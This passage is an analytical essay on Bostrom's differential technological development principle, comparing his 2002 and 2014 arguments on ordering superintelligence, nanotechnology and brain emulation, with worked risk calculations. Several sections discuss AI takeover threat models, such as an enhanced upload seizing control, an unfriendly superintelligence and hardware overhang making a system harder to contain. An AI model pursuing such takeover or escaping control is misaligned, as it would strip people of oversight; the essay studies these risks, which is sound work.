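Apart from preparation time, the argument depends on superintelligence reducing the risk from nanotechnology. Nielsen objects to this premise in a short remark inserted into Bostrom's text. Bostrom claims that faster progress in nanotechnology would shorten the period of vulnerability. Nielsen replies that this is not obvious, because superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

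We can test this with the earlier model of the period of vulnerability, which has a steady disaster rate of 0.05 a year. Suppose a superintelligence arrives at the start and speeds up both projects, possibly by different factors.

| Effect of superintelligence | Attack possible | Defence ready | Gap | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years | 39% |
| Both projects ten times faster | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year | 5% |
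| Attack ten times faster, defence five times | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years | 18% |
| Attack ten times faster, defence twice | Year 2 | Year 15 | 13 years | 48% |

Bostrom's claim holds when both projects speed up equally, and Nielsen's objection holds when the defence speeds up far less than the attack. If the attack speeds up tenfold and the defence fivefold, the gap between them still shrinks, because the defence had more work left and so saves 24 years while the attack saves 18. With a tenfold speed-up for the attack, the gap shrinks only if the defence speeds up by a factor of more than 2.5.

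*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how advanced AI might compress a century of progress into a decade, gives a reason to doubt that the defence would keep up. It predicts that research would speed up most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, while human decisions and institutions would speed up least. A global shield would need factories, deployment across the planet and the consent of many governments, and a superintelligence could not necessarily speed up all of these.

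The yearly chance of disaster might also rise. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it confers power and makes dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not the machine escapes control. If superintelligence let many more people build replicators, the yearly chance of disaster during the gap would be higher. A four-year gap at 0.125 a year is as dangerous as the original ten-year gap at 0.05.

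This objection changes the 1% figure in the two-order calculation. If the risk from superintelligence stays at 20%, developing superintelligence first is better only if it keeps the risk from nanotechnology below 10%. If it raised that risk to 15%, the total risk would be 32%, compared with 28% for developing nanotechnology first.

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains a possible reply. He thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival and could prevent anyone from interfering with its goals. If it was friendly, it would presumably refuse to design replicators for a terrorist and would stop others from building them. No attacker would have comparable help, so it would not matter that attacking was easier than defending.

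The reply depends on there being one superintelligence, or at least one that is far ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world where advanced AI eventually reaches many groups, including terrorists. Deterrence would fail against people willing to die, so defenders would need a working defence against every offensive technology. The paper is pessimistic about this, since some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against.

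A single superintelligence brings other dangers. It might serve only the people who built it, which Bostrom warns against, and states might fight over who gets it first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes superintelligence as a way to fast-track all future military innovation, and warns that the pursuit of such a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act before it is too late. This danger would arise before any superintelligence existed, so it should count among the risks of reaching superintelligence before nanotechnology.

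Nielsen finds it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop other protective technologies, though he calls the prospect unsettling. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an example of differential technological development, and he wonders whether opinions follow whichever danger people are discussing most. Around 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence, and by 2024 this had reversed. Bostrom recognized the danger of superintelligence, but the attention to nanotechnology may have influenced his choice to treat nanotechnology as the problem and superintelligence as the remedy.

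### The exception for whole brain emulation

Bostrom claims that nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence, but he allows one main exception, which concerns whole brain emulation, or "uploading" as he calls it. Scientists would scan a particular brain in fine detail and run the same computations on a computer, preserving the person's memories and personality. Engineers could then make the emulated mind more intelligent by running it faster, giving it more computing power or streamlining its structure.

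If it is important to reach superintelligence through emulation instead of artificial intelligence, there is a case for developing nanotechnology first, because it would make emulation much easier. Bostrom does not say why anyone would prefer emulation. The most likely reason is that, by his definition, a successful emulation preserves the original person's values. The programmers of an artificial intelligence have to specify its goals and may get them wrong, but an emulated person would already care about many of the things other people care about.

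The exception fits badly with another part of the same paper. The first "shriek" on Bostrom's list, a takeover by an enhanced upload, supposes that uploads arrive before human-level artificial intelligence, which is what a person following the exception would be trying to bring about. In the scenario, an emulated person becomes clever enough to improve its own mind, and each improvement makes the next one easier. If this happens suddenly, one mind becomes superhuman while everyone else stays roughly as they were. That mind could then prevent other people from uploading and arrange the world to suit itself.

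Preserving a person's values does not prevent this outcome, because human values include selfishness and a desire for power, and the upload in the scenario is an egoist. Bostrom writes that in the worst case the resulting world would be "worse than worthless". By his definition, takeover by an upload and takeover by a badly programmed machine are both existential disasters, so under maxipok the only question is which is less likely.

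With the same invented figures, the exception is worth following if emulation would bring the risk from superintelligence below 12%, because facing nanotechnology first is then the safer order. Emulation could meet this condition if developers chose the person carefully, or enhanced many people at the same rate so that nobody got far ahead. Bostrom does not propose either precaution.

Nanotechnology would provide better computers for emulation, but people building artificial intelligence could use them too. Delaying superintelligence to favour emulation might therefore speed up artificial intelligence, the route the delay was meant to avoid.

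Bostrom later had doubts about the emulation route. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the 2014 book warns that research on emulation might lead first to artificial intelligence loosely modelled on the brain, which would probably be bad. Emulation might also be followed by a second transition, to artificial intelligence. In the example above, if emulation carried a 5% risk, artificial intelligence could add only about 7% before the total risk exceeded that of the original order. The second transition might be easier to manage, since emulated people would be more capable than we are, but they would have to reduce its risk well below the 20% assumed at the start.

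### Which technology is closer

In 2002, Bostrom wrote that he would like to know how likely superintelligence was to come before advanced nanotechnology. The evidence now points clearly to superintelligence coming first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says there is "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. It also lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that such AI could bring, which is the order Bostrom wanted.

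Molecular nanotechnology has advanced much less. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report the CBN Nano Technologies experiments in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They placed a single pair of carbon atoms correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, a high success rate for chemistry done one molecule at a time. But their largest reported pattern contains 18 carbon atoms, they worked at four degrees above absolute zero, and each molecular tool delivered one pair before they moved to a fresh one.

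Drexler expects AI to determine how quickly nanotechnology advances. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that machine learning has removed a long-standing obstacle by making it possible to design proteins, which could become the parts of early molecular machines. He adds that the chain of developments still needed "remains long".

If these forecasts are right, nobody has to slow nanotechnology for superintelligence to come first. Bostrom's argument for that order would give no reason to hurry, because superintelligence could be delayed by years and still arrive before nanotechnology. Only existing hazards, such as nuclear war and engineered viruses, would still favour speed, and the case for it would depend on whether they are more dangerous than a lack of preparation for superintelligence.

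## The principle as the 2014 book restated it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) rewrote the principle and gave a new argument for it before changing his advice about when superintelligence should arrive. The new wording and argument appear in the book's penultimate chapter, which begins with long-term policy for science and technology in general. He argues there mostly from what he calls the impersonal perspective, which counts everyone equally, whether they are alive today or might live in the distant future. The choice of perspective matters because people who care mainly about their own country can have good reasons to build something that leaves the world worse off.

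### The two wordings compared

The table sets the 2002 definition beside the 2014 one, part by part.

| Part of the definition | 2002 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage to influence | "implementation" | "development" |
| What to slow | "dangerous technologies" | "dangerous and harmful technologies" |
| What to slow first | No priority given | Those that "raise the level of existential risk" |
| What to speed up | "beneficial technologies" | "beneficial technologies" |
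| What to speed up first | Those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies" | Those that "reduce the existential risks posed by nature or by other technologies" |

The change to "development" makes clear that the principle covers research, which a literal reader of the 2002 definition could have excluded. But it also removes any mention of putting a finished defence to use, so anyone who applies the 2014 definition should keep Bostrom's 2002 requirement that people deploy defences in time.

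Adding "harmful" extends the principle to technologies that do serious damage without threatening humanity's future, such as ozone-destroying chemicals. The new wording gives these a lower priority than technologies that raise existential risk.

The phrase "the level of existential risk" also suggests adding up a technology's effects, so a technology that creates one existential risk but removes a larger one lowers the level. Bostrom calls technologies that raise some existential risks and lower others "ambivalent". He strongly recommended surveillance in 2002, but the 2014 book classes it as ambivalent. He writes that advances in surveillance, data mining and lie detection could help countries cooperate and suppress terrorists, but could also make a totalitarian regime permanent.

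The 2002 wording gave priority to technologies that reduce hazards posed by other technologies. The 2014 wording limits this priority to technologies that reduce existential risks, but includes risks from nature. Seat belts are therefore no longer a priority, though they still count as beneficial, because car accidents do not threaten humanity's future. A system for deflecting asteroids is now a priority because it reduces a natural existential risk. Including nature has limited practical effect, since Bostrom thinks the existential risks from nature are comparatively small over the period that matters.

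The 2014 passage also omits the 2002 exception for neutral advances by "responsible" countries, though it still treats who develops a technology as important.

### Where the 2014 wording comes from

Some readers date the new wording to 2019, because Bostrom used it again that year in a paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". This is the idea that civilisation might discover a technology that would almost certainly devastate it unless the world were governed very differently. Nielsen quotes the definition from that paper without mentioning the book. *Differential technological development*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also credits the 2019 paper, even though it quotes the sentences that come just before the definition in the book.

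The definition appears on page 230 of the book's first edition, in the same words as the passage quoted from the 2019 paper, so it dates from 2014. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar handout from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, correctly credits the book. In a note, Bostrom traces the principle back to his 2002 paper.

### The objection that blocking research is futile

To introduce the principle, Bostrom imagines a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a field of research because it might eventually lead to a dangerous technology. Scientists protest that the cut is futile because, if the technology is feasible, somebody will develop it whatever she decides. They add that the more powerful the technology promises to be, the surer we can be that somebody will try.

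He points out that people almost never raise this objection when a policymaker proposes to increase funding, even though it implies that a country could save its money and let researchers abroad do the work. One explanation is that researchers are biased towards arguments that support their own budgets. He also considers a more respectable one, based on national self-interest.

Suppose that a technology gives a small benefit, B, to its inventors and the country that sponsors them, and imposes a larger total harm, H, on everybody. H could be a risk to the rest of the world. Suppose B is 1 unit and H is 5 units spread evenly over twenty countries, or 0.25 each. These figures and those below are invented.

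| What happens | Effect on the whole world | Effect on our country |
|---|---|---|
| We build it | 1 − 5 = −4 | 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 |
| Another country builds it | 1 − 5 = −4 | −0.25 |
| Nobody builds it | 0 | 0 |

A government that cares only about its own country will build the technology whether or not it expects others to, because +0.75 is better than both 0 and −0.25. Every other government has the same incentive, so the world will probably end up at −4.

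Bostrom is more interested in a largely altruistic person who would prefer that nobody build the technology but believes that the harm will happen regardless. That person expects the world's total to be −4 either way, so the only open question is which country gets B, and even a slight preference for their own country is enough to make them favor building it there. Bostrom mocks this attitude with an imaginary announcement that there will soon be a device that destroys the world, followed by the good news that "we got the grant to build it!"

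This reasoning also explains the double standard about funding. If research abroad makes H unavoidable, a funding increase may win B for the country and a cut may lose it, so a patriotic scientist can consistently welcome increases and resist cuts. But this gives no impersonal reason to build, because which country gets B does not matter from that perspective.

The altruist's argument is also fragile. If there is a 90% chance that another country will build the technology, refraining leaves the world with an expected −3.6, compared with −4 from building. Suppose the altruist gives effects on their own country an extra tenth of weight. Building is then worth −4 + 0.075 = −3.925, and refraining is worth −4.025 multiplied by the chance that somebody else builds it. Building is better only if that chance exceeds about 97.5%. Someone who is mostly altruistic therefore needs to be nearly certain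 that somebody else will build the technology, while a selfish government does not need to consider that chance.

The same near-certainty is needed to call the policymaker's cut futile. Suppose a field needs ten more years of work at its present level of effort, her country supplies a fifth of that effort, and progress is proportional to effort. If her country withdraws its share and nobody replaces it, the technology takes 12.5 years. If other countries replace half of it, the technology takes about 11.1 years. The cut causes no delay only if they replace all of it.

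### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom grants a strong form of the idea behind the objection instead of relying on doubts of this kind. He calls it the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases.

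Bostrom had introduced the conjecture five years earlier in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009). The essay begins with a weaker version, that in the long run people will probably obtain most of the important basic capabilities. The conjecture concerns capabilities instead of particular devices, so it could be true even if people never built many possible machines, provided they found some other way to do the same things.

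The essay explains why neglecting a line of research might only postpone its results. People might reach the neglected capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding might make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort would be enough. In a note to the 2014 book, Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the sand piles up at first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills.

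Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but so difficult that people would never manage to develop it. Or an important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues elsewhere. A reader who expects a lasting taboo against some technology therefore has a reason to reject the conjecture. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* overstates the conjecture by omitting the words "important basic" and extending it to every capability the laws of physics allow.

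Bostrom's 2009 essay already contains the main idea of his 2014 reply. Even if people obtain every important capability, he writes, the results may depend on the order in which they develop the technologies, on the laws and culture around them, on individual choices and on chance. People may also never use a capability they have. He made these points in 2009 while discussing how to predict humanity's future, and used them in 2014 to defend a policy.

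### Why timing matters even if everything arrives

Bostrom gives two reasons why the conjecture does not make steering technology futile. One is that its condition might not hold, since development could stop before people have obtained all the capabilities. He says this is especially relevant to existential risk. Extinction would end research, so an early disaster could prevent every later technology, and the order of technologies would then affect which ones people ever obtain.

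The other reason applies even if development continues to the end. It still matters when a technology is developed, who develops it, and in what context. Governments can influence these circumstances by giving or withholding research funds and by other means.

With the earlier figures for B and H, the altruist assumed that the harm would be 5 units whoever built the technology. Suppose instead that refraining delays the technology by a few years, and that engineers meanwhile develop a partial defence that reduces the harm to 4. Another country is still certain to build the technology, but the world's total is now −3 instead of −4, so the altruist should refrain.

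Bostrom argued differently in 2002. He said then that because bans are hard to enforce in practice, people should concentrate on the speed and order of development, which they could affect. A reader who thinks bans often work could reject that premise. In 2014 he concedes almost everything to an opponent who thinks technology is unstoppable, and shows that the principle still holds. Evidence of successful restraint, such as the cases Grace and Nielsen collect, therefore doesn't weaken the newer argument. If some technologies can be stopped permanently, a policymaker has even more influence than Bostrom assumes.

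The technological completion conjecture is often misread. Grace associates it with the belief that technology follows an inevitable path, and *Differential technological development* goes further, using the conjecture's name for the futility argument itself. But Bostrom introduces the conjecture as a premise his opponents may keep, and denies that their conclusion follows from it.

In 2002 Bostrom claimed only that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent. The 2014 conjecture also covers important capabilities with no commercial market, such as biological weapons. If it is true and research continues, slowing a dangerous technology can only postpone it, and a defence has to remain adequate for as long as people retain the capability. Delay is then useful to the extent that people use the time to prepare.

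### Judging policies by differential advantage

After stating the principle, Bostrom suggests that one could evaluate a policy by how much of "a differential advantage" it gives to desired forms of technological development over undesired ones. One would judge a decision, such as a grant or a funding cut, by its effect on the relative speed of several technologies.

Labelling is simpler. A funder supports a technology it judges protective and does not support one it judges dangerous. The table shows why the two methods can give different answers. It assumes that a vaccine is the desired technology and a biological weapon the undesired one.

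| Policy | Vaccine | Weapon | Advantage to the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund a faster way to read genes | 3 years sooner | 2 years sooner | 1 year |
| Fund a vaccine factory | 2 years sooner | No change | 2 years |
| Cut funding for the whole field | 3 years later | 4 years later | 1 year |
| Fund a shared laboratory | 2 years sooner | 3 years sooner | −1 year |

In the example, a faster way to read genes gives the vaccine a small advantage, though a funder who relies on labels might call it neutral because it helps both sides. The cut to the whole field delays the weapon more than the vaccine, though a funder with a list of protective technologies would avoid it because it delays one of them. The shared laboratory speeds up the vaccine but still makes the situation worse.

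Bostrom argues that a hypothetical "universal accelerator", which makes everything happen faster, would change nothing of substance. In the earlier model of the period of vulnerability, doubling the speed of everything shrinks a ten-year gap to five years. But attackers also become twice as active, so the yearly rate of disaster rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and the chance of disaster stays at 39%.

The principle is an unusual way to think about research budgets. In a note, Bostrom cites Harvey Averch's history of American science policy from 1945 to 1984. According to Averch, debates then centred on how much the government should invest and whether it should try to pick winners, with the aim of increasing prosperity and military strength. Both sides assumed that technological progress was good, although critics of that assumption were becoming more prominent.

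The proposal makes sorting technologies easier, because a policymaker has to classify only the outcomes they lead to, not every machine and technique. But somebody still has to say which outcomes are desirable, and missile shields are as hard to classify as before. Bostrom also does not say how to measure the advantage. Counting years is not enough, because a year's lead for a vaccine should count for more if the disease is lethal than if it is mild.

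### Effects that a label leaves out

A policy can also bring about technologies that nobody intended to support. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling", which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, for cases where developing one technology strongly tends to lead to another. The unwanted technology might be a necessary step toward the desired one, or an obvious next step after it. In either case, he says, there is no point in accelerating the desired technology without considering the unwanted one.

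Nanomedicine may be an example, if developing it involves building molecular assemblers. A funder who considered only the label "medicine" would miss the danger from replicators.

The public's reaction to a policy is another effect. Bostrom sets out an argument that he finds in Drexler's work on molecular nanotechnology:

1. The risks of a technology are great, and reducing them will take a period of serious preparation.
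2. Society will start to prepare only when it takes the technology seriously, which will happen only when a large research effort is under way.
3. The earlier that effort begins, the longer it will take to succeed, because the technologies it depends on will be less advanced.
4. An early start therefore gives society more time to prepare, and the research should begin immediately.

The argument begins with a reason to slow a dangerous technology and ends with a recommendation to start developing it. It could even be correct by the standard of differential advantage, if an early start sped up the preparations more than the technology. The second step is the weakest, because people sometimes prepare for a danger before anyone spends much money creating it. Freitas, for example, proposed monitoring and countermeasures for replicators when nobody was close to building one.

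Bostrom does not endorse the argument. He classes it with what he calls second-guessing arguments, which try to get a better response by playing on people's biases than the truth would get. He suggests there may be a moral case against this, partly because it would make it harder to find out what others think or to trust what they say. A policymaker who follows the principle might gain an advantage for protective technology by exaggerating a danger, then lose it when people stop believing official warnings.

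### Widening the principle from technology to ideas

In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon quoted Bostrom's 2002 recommendation and argued for a broader one, "differential intellectual progress", which concerned the order of intellectual progress as well as of technologies. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has compared the related terms, gives their definition as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress".

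This was because they thought a good outcome from artificial intelligence would depend on solving problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone built the first superhuman machine. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals, and value theory studies what is good. A funder who thinks only about technologies might overlook progress in either field, because it consists of ideas.

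Bostrom's 2014 book uses blackmail to show why decision theory could matter. An agent designed to refuse blackmail may never be threatened, because blackmailers have nothing to gain from threatening it. An agent that gives in might later recognise the advantage of refusing, but once it has received a credible threat, it is too late. Better computers would not correct a seriously flawed decision theory, and Bostrom warns that a machine with one might see no reason to change it, which could result in an existential catastrophe.

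The Alignment Forum's *differential intellectual progress* explains why advances in capability increase the danger unless somebody also works on safety. Building a friendly machine requires knowing how to make it intelligent and how to make it friendly, while building an unfriendly one requires only the first. Progress in making machines intelligent therefore brings an unfriendly machine closer, even if it also contributes to a friendly one. The same problem arises when a weapon is developed before its defence, though here the missing defence is a theory of how to make machines friendly.

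Muehlhauser and Salamon describe Bostrom's principle as a special case of theirs. That is true of the technologies Bostrom prioritizes, but he would also accelerate beneficial technologies that have no effect on catastrophic risk, such as a better treatment for arthritis. Their definition does not cover these.

How much their version adds depends on what "technology" means. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom uses the word for any useful information that people can pass on through culture, including language, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and rules for running meetings. In that sense, a decision theory for machines could be a technology, and his principle would already cover it. But in 2002 he treated peace, cooperation and democratic traditions as developments "outside technology", which implies a narrower meaning, and Convergence Analysis also reads the principle that way. A funder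 who reads it narrowly needs the broader version as well.

In 2014 Bostrom kept the word "technologies" in the principle, although he thought that controlling a superintelligence would call for "foresight, reasoning, and theoretical insight". His definition gives priority to technologies that reduce risks from nature or "other" technologies. Research that makes a dangerous machine safe fits this definition only if the safety method counts as a technology separate from the machine.

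Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, extends the idea to education and politics. He favors advancing philosophy, social science, cosmopolitan attitudes and institutions for cooperation, and he suspects that faster technology does more harm than good on the whole, with many exceptions. He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they were about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but he thinks they would still have made worse decisions than people who had centuries longer to learn.

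Tomasik sees difficulties with his own proposals. Education speeds up technology as well as wisdom, and better forecasting might accelerate arms races if only one government used it. He also warns that if the most careful researchers slow down to think while the least careful continue, the careful ones have less chance of shaping the result. This is a version of the altruist's problem with B and H, since restraint by one party helps only if it changes what the others eventually do.

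Convergence Analysis proposes a still broader category, "differential progress", which includes changes that are not mainly intellectual, such as the spread of democracy to countries where people already know about it. The group tentatively advises putting more effort into advancing what reduces risk than into obstructing what increases it, because people like technology and funding and will resist attempts to take them away. Bostrom's imaginary policymaker met this resistance, and her critics would have had less to object to if she had left the field's budget alone and paid for work on protections against what the field might produce.

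## How the 2014 book revised the advice on superintelligence

After restating the principle, Bostrom applies it to superintelligence. He still wants superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, but he no longer repeats his 2003 advice to build it "as soon as possible". He now expects the risk of creating it to fall as people prepare, so a later arrival could be safer even though other dangers continue in the meantime.

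### Why the order does not settle the speed

In the 2014 book, Bostrom keeps the 2002 ordering argument and extends it from nanotechnology to synthetic biology, climate engineering, tools for social control and technologies nobody has yet imagined. He also expects superintelligence to remove nearly all natural existential risk. If a superintelligence formed a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the global level, it could also end wars and technology races.

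Most of these dangers depend on which technologies exist rather than on how much time passes, so they are not necessarily a reason to hurry. A nanotechnological weapon threatens nobody until somebody can build it. An asteroid can strike in any year, but Bostrom thinks such natural risks are small. It therefore matters that superintelligence arrives before the dangerous technologies, but the date itself may matter little. If superintelligence came in 2060 and nanotechnology in 2070, the order would be as good as if they came in 2030 and 2040.

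The 2002 argument depended on the assumption that superintelligence would be equally risky whenever it arrived. In the 2014 book, Bostrom states this assumption and gives reasons to reject it. The main reason is that a later arrival would leave more time to work on the control problem, the problem of making sure a superintelligence does what its makers want. Researchers had only recently recognised this problem, and most of their best ideas were about a decade old or newer. Bostrom expects progress to continue for decades, or for a century or more if the problem proves very hard. He calls this a very strong consideration against superintelligence arriving extremely early.

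Bostrom's other reason is that civilisation may improve in the meantime, as violence declines, countries cooperate more, and people get used to thinking about abstract future risks. He admits that the strength of this reason depends on how optimistic one is about such trends. The control problem is a stronger reason, although new ideas make superintelligence safer only if the people who build it use them.

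### State risk and step risk

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk to weigh the benefit of preparing against the danger of waiting. A state risk comes from being in a condition and grows with the time spent in it. Asteroids pose a state risk, and so does a world of rival armed countries, because each further year brings another chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from a particular transition and ends when the transition is complete. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Creating superintelligence might be a step risk if the final stage were very quick, since the danger would then depend mostly on what people had done beforehand.

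Some invented figures show how the two combine. Suppose that each year without superintelligence carries a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe from other causes, that creating superintelligence today carries a 20% risk, and that success ends both dangers. Creating it today gives humanity an 80% chance of coming through. If people wait ten years, they first have to survive those years, which they do with probability 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990. Waiting is better if

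0.990 × (1 − r) > 0.80,

where r is the transition risk after the delay. This holds when r is below about 19.2%, so the delay pays if ten years of preparation lower the transition risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The background risk over the decade is about 1%, but it matters only in the 80% of cases where the transition would have gone well.

When the transition is more dangerous, a smaller reduction in its risk is enough to justify a delay. If the transition risk is 60%, preparation has to lower it by only about 0.4 percentage points. Bostrom accordingly thinks that slowing superintelligence is most plausible if its risks are much larger than those of other technologies. A higher background risk increases the reduction needed, as the table shows for a transition risk of 20%.

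| Yearly background risk | Chance of surviving ten years | Fall in transition risk needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.08 points |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.8 points |
| 0.5% | 95.1% | 4.1 points |
| 1% | 90.4% | 8.5 points |
| 2% | 81.7% | 17.9 points |

If the background risk exceeds about 2.2% a year, no amount of preparation can justify a ten-year delay.

Bostrom believes the background risk is low. He writes that an existential catastrophe within a decade would be very unlikely if technological conditions stayed as they are. This judgement supports slowing technological development as a whole, which is the case he has in mind, more than it supports delaying superintelligence alone. If synthetic biology and nanotechnology kept advancing during the delay, the background risk could rise, and superintelligence might no longer arrive first.

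The same comparison can suggest how long to wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs a steady background risk against a one-off "transition risk", Toby Ord's name for step risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the background risk lowers it. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, and the transition risk starts at 20% and shrinks by about 5% of its current size each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%, compared with 0.1% lost to background risk. Waiting stays worthwhile for about 46 years, until the transition risk is near 2% and the total risk is about 6% instead of 20%. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best wait is under four years.

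Binder warns that any such estimate is very speculative, but he was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worries that better safety techniques might encourage some selfish people to go ahead sooner, because those who value their own survival should accept larger gambles.

### What the extra time is for

Bostrom doubts that the number of years before superintelligence arrives is the important thing. Some problems require experience to solve. If a future weapon gave every war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe, people would need time to learn to live in peace, and being cleverer might not speed this up much. He thinks the control problem depends more on foresight and theory, since nobody can practise on a superintelligence beforehand. It therefore matters how much thinking people have done by the time superintelligence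 arrives and how able they are then.

The 2014 book changes the argument for intelligence augmentation, one of the broad aids Bostrom wanted to pursue vigorously in 2002. Cleverer researchers would also build superintelligence sooner, leaving fewer years for safety work. Bostrom replies that if the time is shorter only because people are thinking faster, they may get just as much thinking done. He also gives two reasons to expect a net gain. Work on control may depend more on exceptional ability than work on AI does, because AI researchers can make more use of trial and error. More capable societies are also more likely to notice the control problem. He tentatively keeps the 2002 recommendation, but now defends it on the grounds that augmentation may speed up control research more than AI research.

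### The Great Filter objection

Bostrom's case for patience depends on a low background risk, and a 2015 reading group on the book heard an objection to it. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei appeals to the "Great Filter", the improbable step that Bostrom had already considered in 2002 as an explanation for the absence of other civilisations. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet there is no sign that anyone has colonised space around them. Somewhere between a star and a spacefaring civilisation, at least one step must be extremely hard.
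2. On one way of reasoning from the fact that we exist, that step more probably lies ahead of humanity than behind it, and humanity will then probably fail at it too.
3. The step is probably not a takeover by a superintelligence that spreads through space, because such a machine would be as visible as the civilisation that built it.
4. The danger therefore probably comes before superintelligence, and may be something nobody has thought of.

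If she is right, the background risk is higher than Bostrom assumes and the risk from superintelligence is lower. Both changes make delay harder to justify. In the table, the improvement needed rises from 0.8 to 17.9 points when the yearly background risk rises from 0.1% to 2%.

Several members of the group questioned whether a takeover would be visible. A machine could destroy life on Earth without then travelling anywhere, and a friendly one might choose to leave the universe largely alone. Another member noted that the known risks combined do not look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation, and took this as evidence that the filter is behind us. A member also suggested that the hard step was the origin of cells.

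The conclusion also does not fully support the case for speed. An unknown danger before superintelligence might be a state risk, which hurrying would reduce, or a step risk attached to some earlier technology. If it is a step risk, hurrying all of science would bring that technology closer too, and it would be better to reach superintelligence first, as Bostrom already recommends. But nobody could tell which technology to hold back, because the danger is unknown. One member of the group accepted this and proposed accelerating self-replicating robots in space so that something from Earth would survive. These robots are a kind of replicator, the technology Bostrom most wanted to delay. The objection is a good reason to be less confident that the background risk is low, but it depends too much on disputed reasoning about observers to justify a timetable.

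### Faster computers

In 2002 Bostrom also listed information technology among the technologies that could help reduce many kinds of risk. In 2014 he concluded that faster progress in computer hardware is probably undesirable from an impersonal perspective. Better hardware would bring superintelligence sooner, leaving less time to solve the control problem. It could also make up for weaker software, so less skilled teams could succeed, perhaps with brute-force methods that generate many candidate programs and keep the best. These teams would not need to understand the resulting system, which would make it harder to control.

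Hardware also affects how abruptly superintelligence arrives. If computers improve quickly, they will probably be far more powerful than necessary by the time someone finds a working program. Bostrom calls this surplus a "hardware overhang". The program could then improve very fast, leaving people little time to react. It would also be harder to contain because it would need fewer machines. Small projects could compete with large ones, which would be a disadvantage if the large ones are more careful.

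Bostrom sees some advantages in faster hardware. An abrupt rise of superintelligence makes a singleton more likely, and a singleton might solve problems of cooperation that would otherwise cause a later disaster. Computers also made the internet possible, which helped people discuss the dangers of AI. But he thinks existing hardware is already good enough for most tools of that kind. Kenzi Amodei replies that people in the 1800s or the 1960s could have said the same about their own machines and would have been wrong. She still thinks Bostrom is probably right not to celebrate advances in hardware.

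Bostrom says the conclusion could change if other existential risks turned out to be extremely large. He doubts that anyone has much influence over the pace of hardware progress, but thinks it useful to know whether faster or slower progress is better in case a way to influence it appears. In his 2026 working paper on timing, he mentions chip export restrictions and taxes on data centres as measures that would probably slow AI at the margin, even if governments adopted them for other reasons.

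### Whole brain emulation

The 2002 paper made one exception to its preferred order, for whole brain emulation. In the 2014 book, Bostrom examines whether emulation would be safer and doubts each of its three supposed advantages.

- **Understanding.** People know what human minds can do, so an emulation should be more predictable than an unfamiliar machine. But nobody knows how an emulated mind would respond to enhancement, and careful programmers might design an AI to be easier to understand.
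- **Motives.** An emulation might inherit human values, though copying them accurately could require a very detailed scan. Even a perfect copy might be selfish, as in the takeover Bostrom imagined in 2002.
- **Speed.** Emulation might lead to a slower rise in ability, which would give people time to adjust. Bostrom sees no clear reason to expect this, and a slower rise would make it more likely that several powers compete afterwards.

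He also argues that trying for emulation could be worse than not trying. Scientists who map the brain in detail might learn enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows features of the brain without reproducing a particular person. Its engineers could copy parts they did not understand, and it would not have human motives by default. Funding emulation might therefore lead to brain-inspired AI instead, even if the funder considered emulation the best route and brain-inspired AI the worst.

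Even if emulation succeeded, humanity would still face a later transition to AI, which Bostrom considers the more powerful technology. Emulated people might handle that transition better. If the leading project were six months ahead and ran its emulations 100,000 times faster than a human brain, they would have 50,000 years of thinking time before a rival caught up. But humanity would first have to survive the arrival of emulation, and Bostrom finds it very unclear which route carries less total risk.

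Bostrom's verdict is therefore mixed. Promoting emulation makes most sense for somebody who is very pessimistic about controlling AI but not much worried about brain-inspired AI, a second transition or competing powers. That person should also expect both technologies to arrive at about the same time, and want superintelligence neither very early nor very late. Bostrom adds that emulation would give more warning because it needs many laborious steps, and in 2014 he put it at least fifteen or twenty years away. He had asked in 2002 only whether emulation was important enough to change the order, but by 2014 he also thought that a push towards it might not produce it.

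### Whose interests count

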